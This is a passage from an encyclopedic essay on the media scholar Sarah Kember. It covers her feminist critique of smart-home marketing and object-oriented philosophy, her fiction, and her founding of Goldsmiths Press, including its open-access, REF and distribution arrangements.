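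Third, Kember looked at how companies advertise smart homes, which she spoke about at the re:publica conference in Berlin in 2015. The organisers described one of her examples, a Microsoft film about a prototype home of the future. In it, a woman called Janet bakes bread in the kitchen on a smart cooking platter while her husband listens to music on an elaborate hi-fi with his feet on the living-room table. An account of only the platter's sensors and display could leave out that Janet is the one baking. Kember wanted to know why a company free to imagine almost any future technology had shown such an old-fashioned marriage. The organisers suggested that familiar roles might make the new devices less frightening.

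Kember found a similar case in Corning, an American glass manufacturer. In the future she describes, a woman reads her work schedule on a sheet of display glass while cooking on the same material. The woman now has a job as well as the cooking, which Kember called the "re-traditionalization" of women's role.

The films are good evidence for part of the argument, because a company controls every detail of a promotional film and so chooses the division of labour it shows, even if without much thought. But they show what marketing departments expected customers to like, and Kember would need other evidence to show how real households use the devices. The link with philosophy is even weaker. A theory can be convenient for a company without influencing it, and companies had advertised kitchens to women for decades before anyone wrote about flat ontology.

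Saramifar admired the book but objected that Kember criticised the politics of Harman and Bogost without examining their theories in depth. She had objected to Bogost asking whether women, girls and sexiness should have no place "alongside chipmunks, lighthouses, and galoshes". Saramifar replied that clumsy wording is no reason to dismiss a philosophy. Kember also called Fundawear, Durex underwear that a partner can control by phone, sexist and regressive. Saramifar thought this went too far because it did not allow for women who enjoyed it. He conceded that readers might put his disagreement down to his being a man.

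Object-oriented philosophers could also defend themselves with Harman's argument that a thing must be more than its relations, because otherwise nothing about it could explain how it changes or enters into new ones. A smart lock, for example, may fail in a way that neither its designer nor its owner considered, and a critic who looked only at what people had done with the lock so far would have no reason to expect this. Flat ontology is also a claim about existence, not power. Bogost says that all things equally exist but do not exist equally, so he can accept that Janet and her husband do unequal amounts of housework. Kember could answer that a writer who allows for inequality but never studies it has still left it out. That is a fair complaint about what these philosophers choose to write about, but it does not show that their theory is false.

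Her own alternative needed more work. In one chapter she contrasted the clock time that divides women's working days with the many different lives women might lead, but she did not explain how anyone would get from one to the other.

### Janet Smart and other fiction

Kember alternated the essays in *iMedia* with extracts from an unfinished novel, *A Day in the Life of Janet Smart*. The heroine shares a first name with the woman in Microsoft's film. Gotkin writes in *Review of iMedia*, for the feminist journal Catalyst, that these chapters reimagine the women in such promotional videos. Janet has trouble controlling one of her household systems by voice because her five-year-old daughter has named it "fart". She works for a government agency that uses a humanoid machine to predict what citizens will consume. She is horrified to realise that her daughter might be an ideal candidate for a mission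 to Mars, and later watches a scene of herself in a home designed for the first settlers there.

Kember used fiction because she thought companies such as Corning owed much of their influence to storytelling. An essay can point out that a story is sexist, but it doesn't give readers a different story to imagine. Gotkin found the parody "complex and moving" and agreed that left-wing academics had produced plenty of critique and few lasting stories. His review supports the claim that fiction can do something an essay cannot. It is less clear that these chapters could compete with Corning, since they appeared in a £45 academic hardback that Saramifar warned was not for newcomers to the subject.

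Kember had been writing fiction for some years. Goldsmiths Press lists a novel, *The Optical Effects of Lightning* (2011), and two short stories, "The Mysterious Case of Mr Charles D. Levy" (2010) and "An open letter on the subject of life on Mars" (2013). Its profile of her, now several years old, also lists the Janet Smart novel as current work. She was already including fiction in her theoretical books by 2012, when she and Zylinska opened *Life after New Media* with an extract from Kember's "Media, Mars and Metamorphosis". Zylinska contributed photographs to the same book.

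### *Furious*

In the conversation with Weinmayr, Kember described a "boys' citation club" in her field. She said young male scholars were rediscovering ubiquitous computing, chaos and complexity as if feminists had not written about them some twenty years earlier. When these scholars did cite the feminist philosopher Rosi Braidotti, they used her ideas about Gilles Deleuze and left out the feminism.

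Kember had therefore begun a book with the media scholars Caroline Bassett and Kate O'Riordan that would satirise the habit "by only citing women". She compared it to the work of Georges Perec, who wrote a novel without the letter e, and said their book would leave out the "he". But she quickly added that this was "not exactly what we're doing" and that it was hard to do.

Kember wrote *Furious* with Bassett and O'Riordan, and Pluto Press published it in 2019. In the preface, they call the book an angry feminist intervention and object to "gendered writing and citation practices", but they announce no rule against citing men. They express the protest through the book's form instead. It opens with a chapter of poetic prose modelled on earlier feminist writing, and in each of the next three chapters they examine a large claim about technology. In one, they set the promises of genomics against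 one woman's story. In another, they return to the smart home and criticise people who predict the end of work but overlook housework. In the last, they use driving to think about climate and extinction, and question who "we" refers to when people say we are all doomed.

This was more practical than the original joke. A ban on citing men would have made the point about citation vividly, but it would also have made it hard to quote the writers the authors wanted to criticise.

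A limited search found no statement by Kember since 2023 on generative AI, AI safety or AI risk. OIPA, an association of university-based open access publishers, interviewed her in 2023 (*Five minutes with Prof Sarah Kember, Director, Goldsmiths Press*). She called technological progress an ideology and criticised commercial platforms for surveillance and data extraction, but did not mention AI. An undated profile by the Centre for Investigative Journalism describes her as working on gender and artificial intelligence, but the only research it mentions is her articles on face recognition.

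## Goldsmiths Press and the politics of academic publishing

Kember was setting up a publisher while writing *iMedia*. In *Why publish?*, Kember (2016) traces part of her motive to an editor at a well-known publishing house who liked her novel "apart from the bit with all the science in". The reasoning she heard was that men don't buy books by women and women don't like science, so the science should go. She thought academic publishers were just as restrictive in their own way, and that a university press could give scholars more room.

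### Setting up the press

Kember founded Goldsmiths Press with the help of Adrian Driscoll, a publishing consultant, and it launched in 2016. In her 2015 conversation with Weinmayr, she said the university was providing start-up money and expected the press to support itself after four years. The university also covered gaps in cash flow, and its communications staff helped with the website. The four-year plan seems to have been too hopeful, because by 2024 Kember was writing that small presses like hers need a continuing subsidy from their universities.

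MIT Press, a much larger American university press, agreed to market and distribute every title. Goldsmiths announced that the first book, the sociologist Les Back's *Academic Diary*, would come out in April 2016. When Kember showed colleagues the advance copies, they stroked the covers and sniffed the pages. She described the press as "digital first, not digital only", and their reaction supported her view that people would keep buying print.

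Goldsmiths Press publishes monographs (book-length studies of one subject), essays, pamphlets and fiction. Kember told OIPA that she was proudest of making space for academics to write more freely, citing Unidentified Fictional Objects, a series for speculative writing and books that mix theory with fiction, and Gold SF, an imprint for feminist science fiction. Gold SF's *Schrödinger's Wife (And Other Possibilities)*, by Pippa Goldschmidt, reached the shortlist for best collection in the British Science Fiction Association Awards.

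### Open access and the REF

Open access is free online access to research. In green open access, the author deposits a copy in a repository, usually the accepted manuscript before the publisher has copyedited and designed it. Readers often have to wait for an embargo to end, but nobody pays a publication fee. In gold open access, the published version is free from the start, and the publisher often charges the author, funder or university.

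The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the periodic national assessment of research at UK universities. Panels grade publications and other work, and the results affect each university's funding. For the 2021 assessment, the funding bodies required open access for journal articles but not for books. In *Critical issues in open access and scholarly communications*, Kember (2019) says she chose the green open access model for Goldsmiths Press because she expected the funding bodies to extend the rule to books.

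### "Why Publish?"

Kember explained the thinking behind the press in her inaugural professorial lecture, which Goldsmiths (2016) listed for the evening of 26 April 2016. Goldsmiths Press' *Why Publish?* (2016) is dated 6 July, but that must be the date of the web page that archives the video, because on 20 June the journal *Learned Publishing* received Kember's article based on the lecture.

Kember objected first to author fees, which make "the ability to say contingent on the ability to pay". She argued that governments might cover the fees for science and engineering, but that grants for the arts and humanities were small or non-existent. In 2019 she added that universities short of money would have to decide which staff could publish, and that the richest institutions would gain. This is a good argument against fees, but gold open access does not always involve them.

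Kember also argued that free content benefits large companies. Universities have to open their research while Google has no such duty, so openness "effectively feeds us to them". Her example was Academia.edu, a for-profit site where scholars post their papers. It had about 30 million registered users at the time, and the scholars' universities received nothing from it. She wanted universities to link their own repositories into a public alternative. However, a company that profits from a free article does not stop anyone else from reading it, so Kember's complaint about who bears the cost does not show that readers lose anything.

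She overstated the rules when she wrote that the next research audit, the REF, obliged academics to use a licence permitting commercial use. The REF accepted licences that forbid commercial use. The research councils, which fund individual projects, did require a licence permitting it for articles whose fees they paid.

Her third target was the audit. Kember (2014) had already described academic output as "quantified, audited, metricized and individualized" in *Opening Out from Open Access*. She told Weinmayr that scholars now wrote in only two forms, the 7,000-word article and the 70,000-word monograph, and had to produce a monograph about every three years. In the lecture she compared academic metrics to Samuel Beckett's character Molloy, who counts his farts, works out the average and decides he hardly farts at all.

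REF panels accept novels, films and performances as research, so the rules alone cannot explain the uniformity. Universities may be guessing cautiously at what panels will reward, which would affect a lecturer seeking promotion in much the same way as a restrictive rule. Kember worked within the system. She told Weinmayr that the press would have to publish work the REF could count, and conceded that short books, which are quicker to write, would "probably" add to the pressure to publish.

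### Peer review and citation

Many journals in the humanities and social sciences use double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Kember thought some reviewers hid behind anonymity to write vicious reports, and that women and early-career scholars suffered most. She admired the feminist journal *Ada*, where Carol Stabile and her co-editors had replaced anonymous review with open discussion, but noted how much unpaid work the open process took. As a journal editor, she sometimes had to chase ten people to get one article reviewed.

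Her own press has kept anonymous reviewing. According to Goldsmiths Press, at least two outside reviewers assess each proposal, knowing who the author is but staying anonymous themselves unless they ask otherwise. The editorial board then makes the decision, and reviewers also read the finished manuscript. This protects authors less than double-blind review, because a reviewer who is prejudiced against them knows whose work it is.

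The press has done more about citation. When Weinmayr reminded Kember that she had talked about a policy on the proportion of women cited, Kember laughed and said she was "being naughty". The press does ask reviewers of finished manuscripts whether the citations are accurate and inclusive, so reviewers may point out before publication that an author has overlooked the women in a field.

### From author fees to corporate power

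Kember and Janis Jefferies, an artist and professor at Goldsmiths, examined who pays for publishing in a project for the copyright research centre CREATe. They asked how publishers would survive and "how will writers eat" once readers expected everything to be free. Kember argued that copyright had enriched the biggest publishers, but that small ones might need it to stay in business. In 2019 she and Jefferies published an edited collection, *Whose Book Is It Anyway?*, with Open Book Publishers, a scholar-run gold open access press that makes its books free online without requiring authors to pay the fees Kember opposed.

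By 2023 she was writing more about the market power of the largest publishers. That August she and Amy Brand, the director of MIT Press, published "The Corporate Capture of Open-Access Publishing" in the Chronicle of Higher Education. Kember argued there, and to OIPA, that a policy meant to weaken commercial publishers had made them richer. They could charge libraries for subscriptions and authors for open articles in the same journals. They then combined the two charges in agreements under which a library pays one publisher for both reading and publishing. Brand had already complained in "Open access loses when publishers are vilified", published in Times Higher Education, that such deals steer authors towards the journals they cover and put smaller publishers at a disadvantage.

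Kember and Brand also blamed open access campaigners for "a simplistic belief in openness at any cost". They wanted universities to invest in non-profit university presses. Both ran such a press, and Brand's distributed Kember's books, so they stood to gain if universities followed their advice.

Kember (2024) developed the alternative in *Householding*, an essay for the journal Culture Machine. She cited research by George Chen, Alejandro Posada and Leslie Chan, who counted more than 340 mergers and acquisitions by Elsevier in the twenty years to 2017. The company now sells both journals and the tools that universities use to judge the research published in them. Kember borrowed the term "householding" from ecological economics, where it means caring for shared resources so that they last, rather than pursuing growth. In publishing, this would mean regulators making the largest companies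 shrink while university presses shared staff and technology. The presses could also take in journal editors who had walked out on commercial publishers, as the editors of *Gender, Work and Organization* did when they left Wiley in March 2024.

Kember acknowledged the obstacles. No mass resignation had occurred at any of the fifteen journals in a feminist publishing federation she discussed, partly because editors felt loyal to journals they had spent years building. Goldsmiths Press also lacked the staff and infrastructure to take on journals.

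### The case for compulsory open access

Supporters of compulsory open access point out that taxpayers fund much academic research. In 2012 Janet Finch's working group, which advised the British government, called barriers to this research "increasingly unacceptable in an online world" and expected open access to make researchers more efficient and help the economy. One argument for compulsion is that publishing in a prestigious journal helps an academic's career whether or not the public can read it, so few academics will change their habits unless everyone has to.

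Free books seem to be read more. According to MIT Press figures in infoDOCKET's *MIT Press Publishes 2025 Direct to Open (D2O) Impact Report* (2025), the press's open-access humanities and social science books were used 2.26 times as much as its other books in those fields and received 8 per cent more citations. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the books, but price very likely affects use.

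Kember replied that a specialist text can be free and still be unreadable to most people, so access is not the same as accessibility. She also argued that when a government orders open access without paying for it, universities have to find the money, which widens the gap between rich and poor ones. The second argument is more persuasive. The first is a reason to write more clearly, but not to charge the people who can already follow the text.

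Samuel Moore, a researcher on open access, reviewed "Householding" before publication. In their correspondence, Moore and Kember's *Open Peer Review of Householding* (2024), he suggested that commercial publishers would be about as dominant today without author fees or the combined agreements, and pointed out that money and support for open access had helped new university presses to start. Kember answered that the movement had "accelerated the commercial capture of publishing", and that radical politics might undo this but more openness would not. Her own evidence partly supports Moore, since most of the twenty years in which Elsevier made those acquisitions came before the Finch report. Fees and combined agreements may still have made a dominant company more profitable.

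The angriest response was *Antagonize This!*, from punctum books, a small open access press run by scholars. It called Kember and Brand's history of the movement a caricature, and noted that punctum and Open Book Publishers had released hundreds of free books without charging authors fees. Punctum's directors asked why universities, which they considered thoroughly commercial, should be trusted to look after public knowledge. Like Kember, though, they oppose government mandates for books.

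Kember had designed her press around a planned open access requirement for books in the next REF, due in 2029. The funding bodies dropped that requirement in August 2024, but UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, still requires open access within twelve months for monographs resulting from its grants.

### What the press charges

In 2015 Kember said that moving the cost of publishing from readers to authors was a "no-go". In line with this, authors pay nothing on the standard route at Goldsmiths Press, and twelve months after publication they can put the accepted manuscript in their university's repository. In "Householding", Kember defended this delay by arguing that a small press needs time to sell printed copies: "This is not profiteering. It is about survival." The embargo shuts the press out of ScholarLed and the Open Book Collective, two alliances of open access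 publishers that do not allow embargoes.

The press also offers a funded route, which lets authors with a grant or subsidy make the finished book free to readers. It costs £8,500 for a monograph of 50,000 to 80,000 words, plus £3,000 if the inside pages are in colour. This is close to the model Kember rejected, but authors are unlikely to pay personally and can choose the free route instead, so they don't have to pay to be published, which was the danger she warned of in the lecture. Authors without a grant, however, can offer readers only a free manuscript, a year later.

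Kember told OIPA that the £3.5 million in public funding UKRI had set aside for monographs was "derisory". At the fee her own press charges, that would pay for about 410 books, a small fraction of what British academics publish.

### Direct to Open and the change of distributor

Since 2026 Goldsmiths Press has had a third way to pay for open-access books, MIT Press's Direct to Open program. MIT Press started the program in 2021 because monograph sales had fallen. According to MIT News, a typical title once sold 1,500 to 1,700 copies, enough to cover its costs, but now sells 300 to 500.

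Under the programme, libraries pay a yearly fee based on their size. Haddad-Null (2025), in *CRL and NERL Renew Partnership with MIT Press*, explains that each collection of new books has a funding target. If enough libraries sign up by the deadline, the whole collection becomes free to everyone. If they don't, the libraries that paid keep permanent access and no one else gets access. Because a library might let others pay, MIT Press gives participants extra benefits, including access to about 2,500 older books that stay closed to non-members. Neither authors nor readers pay for a book that the programme opens, so it meets Kember's objection to author fees better than her own funded route does.

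Haddad-Null reports that Goldsmiths Press will contribute four new titles in 2026–2028. This probably means four a year, because the article presents the figure of twenty for Duke University Press, the other new partner, in the same way, and Duke describes that figure as annual. In Goldsmiths' announcement, Kember said the programme would promote "a sustainable and ethical future for open access publishing".

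The model's weakness is that a collection can miss its target. MIT Press met its full goal for 2025 and opened more than 80 books, but Duke University Press' *Direct to Open (D2O)* reported in March 2026 that too few libraries had signed up. Duke kept eleven spring titles closed and extended the deadline for nine autumn ones. The Goldsmiths collection may have had the same trouble. According to Goldsmiths Press' *Open access*, the press restricts its open access books to libraries in the programme and keeps the older titles behind a password. The restricted books include Emily Rosamond's *Reputation Warfare*, a study of how standardised reputation metrics intensify struggles over who counts as valuable.

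The press has also moved its sales and distribution from MIT Press to Global Book Sales, which represents independent publishers. A notice on the press's website gives the date as 1 July without a year. MIT Press's autumn 2024 catalogue still included Goldsmiths Press among the publishers it distributed (MIT Press, 2024), and Global Book Sales' *Our Publishers* now lists it as a client, so the move took effect in either 2025 or 2026.

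The change ended the arrangement under which MIT Press sold every Goldsmiths title. Booksellers now order from Ingram in the United States and MDL in Britain, and the main remaining link with MIT Press is Direct to Open, which covers only a few books. Kember had credited MIT Press with giving her press "visibility and credibility". The new distributor also serves publishers specialising in cricket, woodworking and exam preparation, so Goldsmiths Press may have to do more itself to reach academic readers.
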